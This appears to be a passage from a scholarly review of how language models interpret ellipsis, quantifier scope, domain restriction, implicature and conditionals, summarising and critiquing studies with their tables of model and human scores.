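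### Copying the meaning, or coping with the rest of the sentence

In *Is neural semantic parsing good at ellipsis resolution, or isn't it?*, Zhang and Bos (2025) tested semantic parsers, which translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning. The target representations use a version of Kamp's discourse representation theory. For "Ann likes grapes, and Bea does, too", a correct output has to contain the liking and the grapes twice, once for each woman. Zhang and Bos expected this copying to be the hard part of ellipsis, but changed their minds after seeing the results.

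They found 120 texts with ellipsis in a collection of sentences with such representations and corrected the representations of those texts by hand. They also trained seven language models as parsers. Three were older models that use separate parts to read the input and write the output (mBART, mT5 and ByT5). The other four were Qwen2.5, Ministral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

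The researchers broke each representation into small pieces, such as "the liker is Ann", and compared the parser's pieces with the correct ones. Precision is the share of the parser's pieces that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct pieces that the parser found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if a parser produces ten pieces and nine of them match the twelve in the correct representation, precision is 0.9, recall is 0.75 and the score is about 82%. On ordinary test sentences, the seven parsers scored between 82.6% and 96.3%. On the texts with ellipsis, they scored between 66.2% and 83.1% and produced more outputs with a defective structure. Training on up to 600 additional examples of ellipsis written by GPT-4 helped every parser. Ministral then reached 90.6%, the best result. Most of the improvement came from the first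 300 examples.

When Zhang and Bos checked the best parser's output by hand, they found that it had failed to copy the omitted material in only three of the 120 cases. Most of the errors concerned something else:

| Type of error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong discourse relation, such as contrast | 22% |
| Discourse relation attached in the wrong place | 20% |
| Wrong order of scope between tense and negation | 16% |
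| Wrong role, such as who did what | 10% |
| Wrong concept | 10% |
| Wrong antecedent for a pronoun or similar expression | 4% |

Ellipsis often occurs in sentences that are difficult for other reasons. Of the 120 texts, 71 had a negation in the elliptical part, as in "and neither am I". Zhang and Bos conclude that neural parsers are good at ellipsis after all.

That is fair for copying, but finding the antecedent was rarely difficult. In 81% of the texts there was only one candidate verb phrase, and in most of the others the nearest one was correct. The result is closer to Hardt's than it seems, since the two davinci models also did well when the antecedent was in the adjacent clause. The harder cases in Hardt's test, which had a subordinate clause or two actions to distinguish, were mostly missing from this one. Zhang and Bos did not test the parsers on the same 120 texts with the omitted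 words restored, which would have been the most direct way to separate the effect of ellipsis from the effect of the surrounding text.

Meaning can also help a model recover missing words. Cavar and colleagues describe a study by Testa and others that tested whether the early models GPT-2 and BERT could supply an omitted verb. Both models' performance depended on how well the verb suited the words around the gap, and their command of ellipsis was limited overall.

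### Judging and interpreting sentences with missing words

Hwang (2026), in *Acta Psychologica*, compared ten recent language models with 94 people on five constructions that omit words. The questions were whether sentences were grammatical and whether they could have particular interpretations. Each model gave 400 answers and each person gave 40.

Overall, the models distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and possible interpretations from impossible ones. People made both distinctions clearly, but the models had trouble with less frequent constructions such as gapping and sluicing, where they often rejected grammatical sentences and accepted impossible interpretations. A general preference for answering "No" would explain only some of these mistakes. They also differed from the mistakes of the strongest GPT-3 models, which had rejected correct interpretations.

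Larger models were better at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, but not at interpreting it. Reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, didn't improve interpretation either. We would expect this if models learn grammar more readily than the rest of interpretation. These results come from newer models than most of the evidence on pronouns does.

Hwang's conclusion that current language models lack competence in language goes further than the results support. Models that separate possible interpretations from impossible ones across most of the material have learned a good deal about ellipsis, even if they fail on rarer constructions. The questions were also metalinguistic, so a model might reject a gapped sentence when asked about it but still understand it in a story.

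Writing an ellipsis is a different skill from interpreting one. Naidenova, Bulykina and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of verb ellipsis generation by large language models (LLMs)*, compared how models and people produce sentences with omitted verbs and found that they used similar strategies. They also question whether the usual ways of scoring this output are valid, so the similarity is not strong evidence that models interpret ellipses as people do.

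### Backward sluicing and hidden structure

An experiment with human readers offers some support for the view that omitted words have syntactic structure. It builds on the theory that ordinary question words such as "who" and "which" move to the front of a sentence in stages, stopping at the beginning of each clause on the way. In "the manager who the consultant claimed that the new proposal had pleased", the clause that starts with "that" provides a stopping place between "who" and "pleased". In "the manager who the consultant's claim about the new proposal had pleased", a long noun phrase separates the two words and provides no stopping place. People read "pleased" faster in the version with the extra clause, as if the stop had brought "who" closer to its verb.

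In 2025 Kim and colleagues tested 120 people on backward sluicing, where the omitted clause comes before its antecedent. Their sentences began with something like "I don't know which manager". Some continued with "but the consultant claimed that the new proposal had pleased one of the managers", and others used a version about "the consultant's claim". Readers again found "pleased" easier in the "claimed that" version, which has an extra clause. "Which manager" has no visible verb of its own, so Kim and colleagues inferred that readers build a hidden structure for the omitted clause that parallels the antecedent's.

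Koo and Kim (2026), in *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models*, looked for the same effect in GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo and OPT, three small models released no later than 2022. They measured the surprisal of "pleased" in 24 sets of sentences. GPT-Neo and OPT showed no reliable difference between the two versions. For GPT-2 XL, surprisal in backward sluicing was 1.4 bits higher after the extra clause, the opposite of the human pattern. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 2.79 bits, so the true difference could be close to zero.

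The models showed no human-like effect in ordinary questions either, so the results are not evidence of a problem specific to ellipsis. Surprisal may also be the wrong measure. The proposed explanation for the human effect is that a nearer "who" is easier to retrieve from memory, but easier retrieval need not make "pleased" more predictable. A model could represent the hidden structure and still give "pleased" the same probability in both versions.

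Koo and Kim nevertheless take the results as evidence that people are born with some knowledge of grammar that they could not learn from language input alone. The failure of three small models is weak evidence for this, since a larger model or one with different training might succeed on the same input. Koo and Kim acknowledge that their negative results may not apply to larger models such as Llama 3.

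## How quantifiers are interpreted

"Every farmer owns a donkey" has no pronoun and no missing words, but a reader still has to choose between two meanings. In logic and in words, they are:

- Surface scope: ∀y[farmer(y) → ∃x[donkey(x) ∧ owns(y, x)]]. For every farmer, there is a donkey that he or she owns.
- Inverse scope: ∃x[donkey(x) ∧ ∀y[farmer(y) → owns(y, x)]]. There is a donkey that every farmer owns.

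In the surface formula, ∃x is inside the part that applies to each farmer, so the farmers can own different donkeys. In the inverse formula, ∃x is outside that part, so all the farmers must own the same donkey.

The surface reading of "Every farmer owns a donkey" is true whenever the inverse reading is, because if one donkey belongs to every farmer, then every farmer owns a donkey. People who accept the sentence as a description of a village with one shared donkey may therefore have only the surface reading in mind. "A farmer owns every donkey" is a better test of inverse scope. Its surface reading is that one farmer owns all the donkeys, and its inverse reading is that every donkey belongs to some farmer, possibly a different one for each donkey. If each donkey in the village belongs to a different farmer, only the inverse reading is true, so anyone who accepts the sentence there must be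 using that reading.

Sentences with numbers can have a third reading, in which neither quantifier depends on the other. The survey *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* calls this branching quantification. "Three farmers own four donkeys" can mean that each of three farmers owns four donkeys, possibly twelve donkeys in all. It can also mean that each of four donkeys has three owners, possibly twelve people in all. On the branching reading, there are only three farmers and four donkeys, and each farmer has a share in each donkey.

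### How world knowledge selects a reading

Two sentences from Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, have the same structure as the one about the farmers:

- "Every conference attendee ate a Big Mac."
- "Every conference attendee attended a networking event."

Readers take the first sentence to involve many burgers and the second to involve one event. Grammar can't explain the difference, because both sentences have "every" in the subject and "a" in the object. Readers rely instead on knowing that two people seldom eat the same burger and that a networking event needs more than one guest.

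Scope ambiguity also arises with negation. "Every vote doesn't count" can mean that no vote counts (surface scope) or that not all votes count (inverse scope). Attali, Scontras and colleagues (2023), in *Using world knowledge to interpret quantifier-scope ambiguity*, studied such sentences using a collection of real examples, experiments and a computer model. They found that shared expectations about the world help explain which reading people choose. For instance, someone who assumes that election officials count most votes will probably take the sentence to mean that not all votes count.

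Sentences without "every" can have the same two readings. "Cats are not reptiles" normally means that no cat is a reptile, but a formal grammar of English also allows the much weaker "not all cats are reptiles". *FOL-Proof* (2026) reports that a program for checking language models' translations of English into logic accepted 42 translations that disagreed with the reference answers in a set of logic problems. All 42 gave the weaker reading of a sentence of the form "As are not B", and the program accepted them because the grammar allowed that reading.

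### Domain restriction

A teacher who looks up from a pile of exam papers and says "Everyone passed" is not claiming that eight billion people passed. "Everyone" means everyone in the class. Linguists call this domain restriction: the context limits the set of people or things that a quantifier is about. In logic, the restriction is an extra condition, C:

∀x[(person(x) ∧ C(x)) → passed(x)]

Suppose Ann and Ben are in the teacher's class and passed, while Dee is in another class and failed. The sentence is true if C covers only the teacher's class and false if it covers the whole year group. Similarly, "There is no beer" can be true of a refrigerator while the shop next door has plenty.

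The noun after a quantifier also restricts it, but that restriction is part of the sentence's literal meaning. Westerståhl's *Explaining Quantifier Restriction* gives the example "Most students came to the party", whose truth doesn't depend on how many non-students came. Context may narrow "students" further, perhaps to those in one department. Linguists disagree about whether this unstated restriction attaches to the quantifier or to the noun, but on either view the listener has to supply it.

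Listeners can get the restriction from the context of the utterance or from the utterance itself, a distinction Geurts and van Tiel make in *When "all the five circles" are four*. If a conversation has been about one group of kangaroos, "every kangaroo" will probably mean every kangaroo in that group. A sentence can also restrict its own quantifier through a presupposition, something it takes for granted. "Every student returned the book she had borrowed" presupposes that the students had borrowed books, so a listener may ignore those who hadn't.

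The domain can also affect the choice of scope. "Every farmer owns a donkey" suggests many donkeys if it is about a whole country, but a shared donkey becomes much more likely if it is about three partners who run one small farm.

Direct tests of domain restriction in language models are hard to find. The closest is in *Limits for Learning with Language Models* (2023), which gave models short lists such as "a₁ is blue, a₂ is red" and tested whether they could tell if "Everything is blue" was true of the list. BERT-large could not do this reliably with two objects, nor could RoBERTa-large with five. Both models predate today's chatbots, and the list stated the domain explicitly, so the task left out the hard part of domain restriction, which is inferring the domain from context. A proper test would keep the sentence "Everyone passed" the same, change which group the conversation was about,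 and ask whether a particular person outside that group had passed.

### Choosing the reading that people prefer

Scope has had much more attention. Kamath and colleagues started with about 1,700 sentences and phrases from logic puzzles in an American law school entrance test. They kept the 153 that had two possible scope readings and for which at least 75% of the people they asked preferred the same one. People preferred the surface reading for 112 of these and the inverse reading for 41.

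For each sentence, the researchers wrote two statements, one for each reading. After "There are exactly six chairs evenly spaced around a circular table", the models chose between "the six chairs are all around the same table" and "the six chairs aren't all around the same table". Every item appeared twice, with the statements in both orders, so a model that always chose option A would score 50%. As a control, the researchers gave the models the two statements without the original sentence.

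| | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 91% | 75% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80% | 67% |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 58% | 58% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 58% | 67% |

The control, which leaves out the sentence, shows how often a model can answer correctly by picking the more plausible statement. GPT-4 did so 75% of the time, so the same score on the full test would not have been evidence that it had interpreted anything. With the sentence, GPT-4's errors fell from 25% to 2%. The smaller Llama 2 did better without the sentence.

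The control doesn't completely isolate scope, because removing the sentence about the chairs also removes the information that chairs are evenly spaced around a circular table. That information would help a reader who had never considered a second reading. A stricter control would replace the sentence with an unambiguous one about the same chairs and tables.

The human score measures how often each of 68 participants agreed with the majority of an earlier group. GPT-4 therefore predicted the popular reading more reliably than a typical participant did, but it didn't necessarily understand the sentences better. Like people, it did about equally well whether the surface or the inverse reading was preferred, whereas text-davinci-003 scored 94% when the surface reading was preferred and 84% when the inverse reading was.

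To check the results on more material, Kamath and colleagues had GPT-4 write new sentences modelled on the old ones and on others they had written by hand. After people had judged them, 837 sentences remained. GPT-4 scored 96% on these, and 72% when the sentence was left out. Its own sentences may have been easier for it, but the largest Llama 2, which did not write them, scored 89% with the sentence and 72% without it.

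These results contradict the claim that models lag behind people in this kind of interpretation. They also contradict *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023), which concluded from a chatbot's mistakes that choosing scope with background knowledge was "clearly beyond these statistical models". When asked how many states were involved in "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment", the chatbot answered as if there were only one, though most speakers would think of several. It made a similar mistake with a sentence about a BBC journalist and every civil war, which most readers would take to involve different journalists. But a few mistakes by one chatbot did not show that the task was beyond all such models.

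Each of Kamath's sentences had a clearly preferred reading even without any surrounding text, so the experiment tested world knowledge more than discourse. The researchers point out that it did not test whether a model changes its reading of a sentence when the context changes. For example, "Ada often studies with a few of her friends" is about no friends in particular if the context is that Ada finds it hard to study alone, but it is about Rohan and Jo if the context is that the three of them prepare for exams together. A model might interpret the sentences about burgers and networking events correctly and still read the sentence about Ada the same way in both contexts.

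### Noticing that there are two readings

In a further experiment, Kamath and colleagues tested whether models are sensitive to the ambiguity itself, using sentences with no strong favourite. One of their examples is "Bachi usually meets two professors". With surface scope, Bachi usually meets some pair of professors, perhaps a different pair each time. With inverse scope, there are two particular professors whom Bachi usually meets. Two continuations separate the readings:

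- F₁: "He likes those two professors" fits only the inverse reading.
- F₂: "It's a different pair each time" fits only the surface reading.

As a control, the researchers also measured both continuations after a similar but unambiguous sentence. For this example, "There are two professors whom Bachi usually meets" would do, since it allows F₁ but not F₂. If S is the ambiguous sentence and S_c the control, the ambiguity score is:

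α = [log P(F₁ | S_c) − log P(F₂ | S_c)] − [log P(F₁ | S) − log P(F₂ | S)]

A positive score means that the model favours F₁ over F₂ more strongly after the control than after the ambiguous sentence. The invented numbers below show how it works, with logarithms to base 2:

| Context | P(F₁) | P(F₂) | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 16 | 4 |
| Ambiguous sentence, model A | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2 | 1 |
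| Ambiguous sentence, model B | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 1/8 | −3 |

Model A's score is 4 − 1 = 3. It treats both continuations as reasonable after the ambiguous sentence, as a reader who noticed both meanings would.

Larger models did well by this measure. On 29 handwritten items, text-davinci-003 scored positive on all of them and the smallest GPT-2 on 52%. On a larger set of 110 items, text-davinci-003 scored positive on 90%. The researchers also calculated a similar score from people's ratings of how natural each continuation sounded. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.62 on the small set and 0.48 on the large one, which is moderate agreement about which sentences are more ambiguous.

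A positive score rules out a model that treats the ambiguous sentence just like the control, but it doesn't show that a model has both readings available. Suppose model B gives the same probabilities as model A after the control but uses only the surface reading of the ambiguous sentence. After the ambiguous sentence, it then gives F₂ a higher probability than F₁, and its score is 4 − (−3) = 7, higher than model A's.

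This affects how to explain the last of Kamath's results. The researchers turned a random sample of the larger set into true-or-false questions, such as whether an ambiguous sentence "may", "cannot" or "can only" have a given meaning. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo both scored 64%, and the Llama 2 models scored between 44% and 59%, where chance was 50%. Kamath and colleagues suggest that models may capture ambiguity without being able to report on it, as Hu and Levy found for other judgements about language. Another possibility is that the models may have settled on one reading, which would produce good ambiguity scores and poor answers about what else the sentence could mean. GPT-4's two high scores don't help decide between these explanations, because they came from the task of choosing the preferred reading. The researchers could not calculate its ambiguity score because OpenAI did not provide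 the necessary probabilities.

Other evidence suggests that models do tend to settle on one reading. Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, had models translate ambiguous sentences into logic. In most cases, a model that could produce one of the two translations never produced the other. For scope, models generally produced the translation people preferred, but they were more extreme than people, often giving every sentence of a type the same very high or very low probability.

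Database questions can be used to look for the same habit, because a program has to translate each one into a precise query. Someone who asks "What activities does each gym offer?" may want a separate list for each gym or only the activities that all the gyms have in common. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) contains 501 questions with this kind of scope ambiguity, along with others that are ambiguous in different ways. Each scope question has two correct queries, and recall is the share of correct queries that a model finds. The best model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, had a recall of 31% on ambiguous questions of all kinds, compared with 66% on unambiguous ones.

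Despite these figures, Llama 3 may have interpreted ambiguous questions about as well as clear ones but given only one interpretation of the ambiguous ones. A model that wrote only one query for each ambiguous question and got it right 66% of the time would have a recall of 33% on questions with two correct queries. Saparina and Lapata found that models often captured just one interpretation.

Models can learn to mention more interpretations. In a later paper, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to list the possible interpretations of a question, each with its answer. When a question was ambiguous, the reward was the share of valid answers the model found. For the question about gyms, one of the two answers would earn 0.5 and both would earn 1. When a question was clear, adding a spurious second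 answer to a correct one reduced the reward from 1 to 0.5, so the model could not do well by always listing alternatives.

The trained model found more of the valid answers than the methods Saparina and Lapata compared it with, both on database questions and on questions about short passages. It learned to do this from the answers alone, without labelled interpretations. Because a small model could learn this, the result suggests that models leave out a second reading partly because of how they are trained. In preliminary tests, reasoning models were no better at handling ambiguity.

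### "A child climbed every tree" in English and Chinese

The order of "every" and "a" matters in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025), which tested seven small models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters: two versions of BERT, two of GPT-2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 and two Llama models. One GPT-2 model and one Llama model had been trained on Chinese.

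Each sentence came with two stories. For "Every child climbed a tree", one story had three children each choose a different tree, which suits the surface reading. In the other, they took turns on the only big tree in the playground, which suits the inverse reading. The researchers measured the surprisal of the sentence after each story and treated the story with the lower surprisal as the one whose reading the model preferred. The table gives the average surprisal for three of the models in English:

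| Model | "Every child climbed a tree": surface story, inverse story | "A child climbed every tree": surface story, inverse story |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 1.4, 1.7 | 2.5, 2.6 |
| GPT-2, trained on English | 3.4, 3.8 | 4.6, 4.3 |
| Llama, trained on English | 3.1, 3.4 | 4.4, 4.0 |

With "every" first, the models generally preferred the surface reading, as people do. With "a" first, four of the seven significantly preferred the inverse reading, in which different children climbed different trees, and the other three showed no significant preference. People strongly prefer the surface reading of these sentences. Fang and colleagues discuss two explanations for why people's preference is stronger with "a" first than with "every" first. One is that "Every child climbed a tree" is still true on its surface reading when all the children climbed the same tree, so people have little reason to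 reject it. The other is that people who hear "a child" at the start of a sentence think of one particular child and are reluctant to replace that child with several.

The models' preference for the inverse reading does differ from human behavior, but the test may exaggerate the difference. The two stories differ in many words, and the researchers did not measure an unambiguous control sentence after each. A story in which several children climb several trees could make "every tree" more predictable than a story about one child does, however the model interprets "a child". The results for sentences with "every" first have a related problem. The sample story for the surface reading contains "Every child climbed a tree" almost at the end, and models assign a higher probability to a sentence that has just appeared. The comparison is fair only if the other story repeats the sentence just as closely.

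Linguists have traditionally held that Chinese allows only surface scope in such sentences, though some experiments suggest that speakers can also get the inverse reading. People in an earlier study by Fang rated inverse readings lower in Chinese than in English. Only the two BERT models showed this difference for both word orders. The Chinese-trained Llama showed it when "a" came first, and most of the other models showed the opposite.

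Fang and colleagues also compared models with native speakers and learners of both languages, using a similarity score developed by Duan and colleagues. Most groups' scores were above 0.7, which they regard as promising. But when "a" came first, the models scored highest against native English speakers, even though several models preferred the opposite reading from those speakers. A single score for overall similarity can evidently miss a disagreement about which reading is better. The models and the people had also read different items.

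He and Fang (2025), in *Scope Interpretation*, measured how quickly people read sentences with "a" before "every". Surface readings were faster than inverse readings, and the difference appeared towards the end of the sentence. Inverse readings were less available in Chinese than in English. BERT models resembled people in English but not in Chinese.

Fang and colleagues' 2025 study included only one fairly recent model, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from that year, as an exploratory test. They asked it to rate from 0 to 1 how likely the sentence was to follow each story. It preferred the surface reading in 96.7% of Chinese cases and just over 73% of English ones, which matches the human difference between the languages. The ratings are the model's answers to a question, so they are not comparable with surprisal, and the percentages combine both word orders. Still, the results are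 no evidence that the small models' preference for inverse scope persists in larger ones.

*Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs*, a May 2026 version of the study, adds an experiment in which models responded as monolingual or bilingual speakers of English or Chinese. These personas influenced the models' behaviour. The main conclusions are otherwise the same as in 2025, namely that most models prefer surface scope and only some distinguish between the two languages as people do.

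### "Few", "most" and the size of the model

Some quantifiers depend on context even when their scope is clear. Generalised quantifier theory, a standard account of their meaning, treats a quantifier as a relation between two sets. "All farmers are rich" is true if the set of farmers is contained in the set of rich people, and "No farmers are rich" is true if the two sets have no members in common. "Few" needs an extra number, as *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains:

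"Few P are Q" is true if |P ∩ Q| < n, where n is a small number that depends on the context

Thirty guests may be few at a wedding and a great many at a dinner. People also disagree about where to draw the line, which makes comparison with models harder. *VAQUUM* (2025), a study of vague quantifiers and images, cites a 2024 experiment with questions such as whether "many" balls are yellow when there are 500 in total. Language models' answers were closer to people's for precise quantifiers than for vague ones. ("Some" raises a different question, whether the speaker means "not all", which belongs with implicature.)

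The best-known result about "few" avoids the question of exact numbers. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, used 960 sentences from an experiment on people's brain responses. The sentences came in sets of eight, such as:

- "Most squirrels gather nuts" and "Most squirrels gather nails".
- "Few squirrels gather nuts" and "Few squirrels gather nails".
- The same four endings with "often" and "rarely" in place of "most" and "few".

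After "most" or "often", a model was right if it gave the typical word, "nuts", a lower surprisal than "nails". After "few" or "rarely", it was right if it did the opposite. The researchers tested 22 models, none of them newer than 2022. With "most" and similar expressions, the models were right between 83% and 98% of the time. With "few" and similar expressions, all of them were far below the 50% expected by chance, and the largest models were generally worse than the smallest:

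| Series | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.2% (117 million parameters) | 8.8% (1.5 billion) |
| GPT-3 | 9.2% (2.7 billion) | 3.8% (175 billion) |
| InstructGPT | 17.9% (2.7 billion) | 4.2% (175 billion) |
| GPT-Neo and GPT-J | 17.9% (125 million) | 6.2% (6 billion) |
| OPT | 12.9% (125 million) | 3.3% (13 billion) |

Performance falls as models get larger, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. Michaelov and Bergen's explanation is that larger models have learned more about what squirrels typically gather but are hardly any more sensitive to the quantifier. No model was right after both "most" and "few" for more than 5% of the matched sets.

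The original experiment measured the N400 as people read, a brain response that is stronger when a word is unexpected. "Few farmers grow crops" produced a weaker response than "Few farmers grow worms", although people later judged the sentence about crops to be less plausible. The larger models may therefore have come closer to people's immediate expectations while moving further from their later judgements.

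"Few squirrels gather nuts" can begin a sensible sentence, such as "Few squirrels gather nuts in the summer", so Michaelov and Bergen repeated the test with a full stop after the last word to exclude such continuations. Scores rose a little, and the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT did slightly better than the next size down, but the largest models still scored well below the smallest. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was right 11.2% of the time.

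Even with the full stop, "nails" is probably not the right prediction. People usually say "few" to correct an expectation, and nobody expects squirrels to gather nails. "Few squirrels gather nails" is true but hardly worth saying, so a good model of what people write should give it a low probability. The test uses the truth of a sentence to judge whether a model should predict it.

*Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2023) gives more direct evidence against the test. Gupta used Michaelov and Bergen's published probabilities to measure how often the models preferred the typical word with no quantifier, as in "Squirrels gather nuts". The results changed with model size in almost exactly the same way. The falling scores for "few" therefore mostly reflected larger models' better knowledge of what is typical.

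Gupta's alternative is to keep the final word the same and change the quantifier. Invented surprisals for one of the sets of sentences show the difference:

| Context | "mail" | "oil" |
|---|---|---|
| "Most postmen carry" | 4 bits | 12 bits |
| "Few postmen carry" | 6 bits | 11 bits |

This model fails on "few" in Michaelov and Bergen's test, because "mail" is still more predictable than "oil". It passes both comparisons in Gupta's test, because "few" has made "mail" less predictable and "oil" more predictable. Larger models did better on Gupta's test, which removes the inverse scaling for "few". But the score peaked at about 61% for the largest GPT-3, with chance at 50%, so the quantifier had only a weak effect on what these models predicted.

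In another comparison, Gupta measured how much adding each quantifier to a phrase changed the surprisal of a word in it. Larger models did better with "few" but worse with "most", which Gupta describes as a new case of inverse scaling. The comparison assumes that adding "most" to "Postmen carry mail" should make "mail" more predictable, but it is not clear why. "Postmen carry mail" already describes what postmen generally do, and "Most postmen carry mail" is, if anything, weaker, since it suggests that some don't, so a model could interpret both sentences correctly and still fail this test.

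Gupta ran no new models, so both analyses describe systems from 2022 or earlier. They give good evidence that those systems made little use of "few" and "most" when predicting the next word, but weak evidence that this problem worsened with model size.

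## What listeners infer beyond the literal meaning

"Some students passed" is literally true even if every student passed, since "some" requires only that at least one did. Most listeners nevertheless conclude that not all of them passed. This conclusion is an implicature, something a speaker conveys without literally saying it, so listeners still have to infer it after working out the scope of "some" and which students the speaker has in mind.

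The philosopher Paul Grice explained implicatures as the result of reasoning about a cooperative speaker. If the speaker is a teacher who has just marked an exam, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Literally, the teacher has said that at least one student passed: ∃x[student(x) ∧ passed(x)].
2. "All students passed" would have been just as easy to say and more informative.
3. A cooperative speaker gives the information that the listener needs, so a teacher who believed that all the students had passed would have said so.
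4. The teacher therefore doesn't believe that they all passed.
5. The teacher has marked every paper and knows whether they all passed.
6. So the teacher believes that not all of them did, which adds ¬∀x[student(x) → passed(x)] to the literal meaning.

A teacher who has marked only half the papers may say "Some students passed" without knowing whether the rest did. Step 5 then fails, and the listener can conclude only that the teacher isn't sure whether all the students passed.

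The teacher can also cancel the inference by adding "In fact, they all did". This corrects what the listener inferred but does not contradict the teacher's original statement.

Linguists call the step from "some" to "not all" a scalar implicature, because "some" is weaker than "all" on the same scale. Other scales produce such inferences less reliably. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, notes that people infer "not hot" from "The coffee is warm" much less consistently. Some implicatures depend on the conversation rather than on a particular word. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, give the example of someone who answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves", which means no only because of the question.

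### Implicature, presupposition and entailment

"Some of Ann's students passed" entails that at least one student passed, implicates that not all of them did, and presupposes that Ann has students. Each has its own test:

- Denying an entailment produces a contradiction, as in "Some of Ann's students passed, but none of them did".
- A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradiction, as in "Some of Ann's students passed. In fact, they all did".
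- A presupposition survives when the statement becomes a question. "Did some of Ann's students pass?" still takes for granted that Ann has students, but it no longer conveys that anybody passed.

### The question under discussion

The strength of an implicature depends partly on the question under discussion, which is the question the people in a conversation are trying to answer. Craige Roberts introduced the idea in 1996. Suppose someone asks "Did all the students pass?" and the teacher replies "Some did". The listener wants to know whether all of them passed, and the teacher has avoided saying so, so the listener readily infers that not all did.

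If the question is "Did anyone pass?", the same reply is a complete answer. "All" would add information that nobody asked for, so step 3 no longer applies, and the listener has little reason to conclude that anyone failed. Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, point out that earlier tests of "some" in language models had not varied the context this way.

### Why "if" often means "only if"

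"If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" conveys more than it literally means. In classical logic, "if p, then q" is equivalent to ¬p ∨ q ("not p, or q"), so the promise is false only if you mow the lawn and don't get paid. The speaker could pay you for something else, such as cooking dinner, without breaking it. Most people still understand the sentence as p ↔ q ("q if and only if p") and expect no money without mowing.

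The reasoning resembles Grice's. A speaker who meant to pay in any case could have said "I'll pay you", and one who would also pay for cooking dinner could have said so. Because the speaker mentioned only the lawn, the listener concludes that mowing it is the only relevant way to earn the money. The speaker can cancel this inference by adding "I'll also pay you if you cook dinner".

"If you're thirsty, there's beer in the fridge" has the same form, but nobody concludes that the beer is there only if they are thirsty. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals, after an example by the philosopher J. L. Austin. A listener can work out that there is beer in any case:

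1. The speaker rules out one combination, in which you are thirsty and there is no beer.
2. The speaker thinks that you may be thirsty.
3. Your thirst has no bearing on what is in the fridge. If the speaker thought that the beer might be missing, they would also have to allow that you might be thirsty while it was missing.
4. Step 1 excludes that combination, so the speaker must be sure that there is beer.

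The "if" clause only indicates when the information might be useful. The argument fails at step 3 for the lawn example, because payment does depend on mowing.

### Conditionals in four languages

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 313 people with 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, testing the models in October and November 2025. In one item, Mary says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money. The study counted "no" as correct because it reflects the "only if" reading. In another item, Mary says "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", John is not hungry, and the question is whether there is pizza. The correct answer was "yes".

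In control items, the "if" clause was true and the context stated whether the rest was true as well. Models did about as well as people on these. They did much worse when the "if" clause was false and the answer depended on an inference. The table shows the percentage of expected answers on those items:

| | Ordinary conditionals ("only if") | Biscuit conditionals |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88 | 57 |
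| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 97.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| Falcon, 7 billion parameters | 5.6 | 47.2 |

Kimi K2, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 came closest to people in overall accuracy. All four were among eight models that drew the "only if" inference in every case, even in the pizza example. They matched people on the lawn example because always drawing that inference happens to give the right answer there.

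Another twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to literal logic and generally drew neither inference. Taken literally, neither of Mary's sentences settles the question when the "if" clause is false. A model that always answered "yes" or always answered "no" would do well on one type of conditional, so Gemini's low scores on both suggest that it mostly answered that Mary's words didn't settle the question. That answer is logically correct but was scored as an error.

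Reasoning models did no better than other models, and closed models did no better than open ones. The models had similar difficulty in all four languages, including English and the less widely spoken Catalan.

### Overlooking the empty case

"Fewer than three circles are red" is literally true if no circles are red, but people often infer that some are. One explanation is the neglect-zero effect, a tendency to overlook cases that make a sentence true only because some set is empty. Unlike the inference from "some" to "not all", this effect need not involve reasoning about what else the speaker could have said. People may find it easier to think about red circles than about their absence.

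*Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models* (Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2026) adapted a picture-matching experiment for six models by describing the pictures in words. In the main trials, a model read "Fewer than three of the circles are red" and a description of a picture with no red circles. It could accept that picture or choose a hidden "better picture", which the instructions said to choose only if the first one didn't match.

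In the baseline version, people accepted the empty case 49.0% of the time. Llama 4 Scout accepted it about as often (49.5%). GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, accepted it 99.1% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 97.2%, so these two almost never drew the inference.

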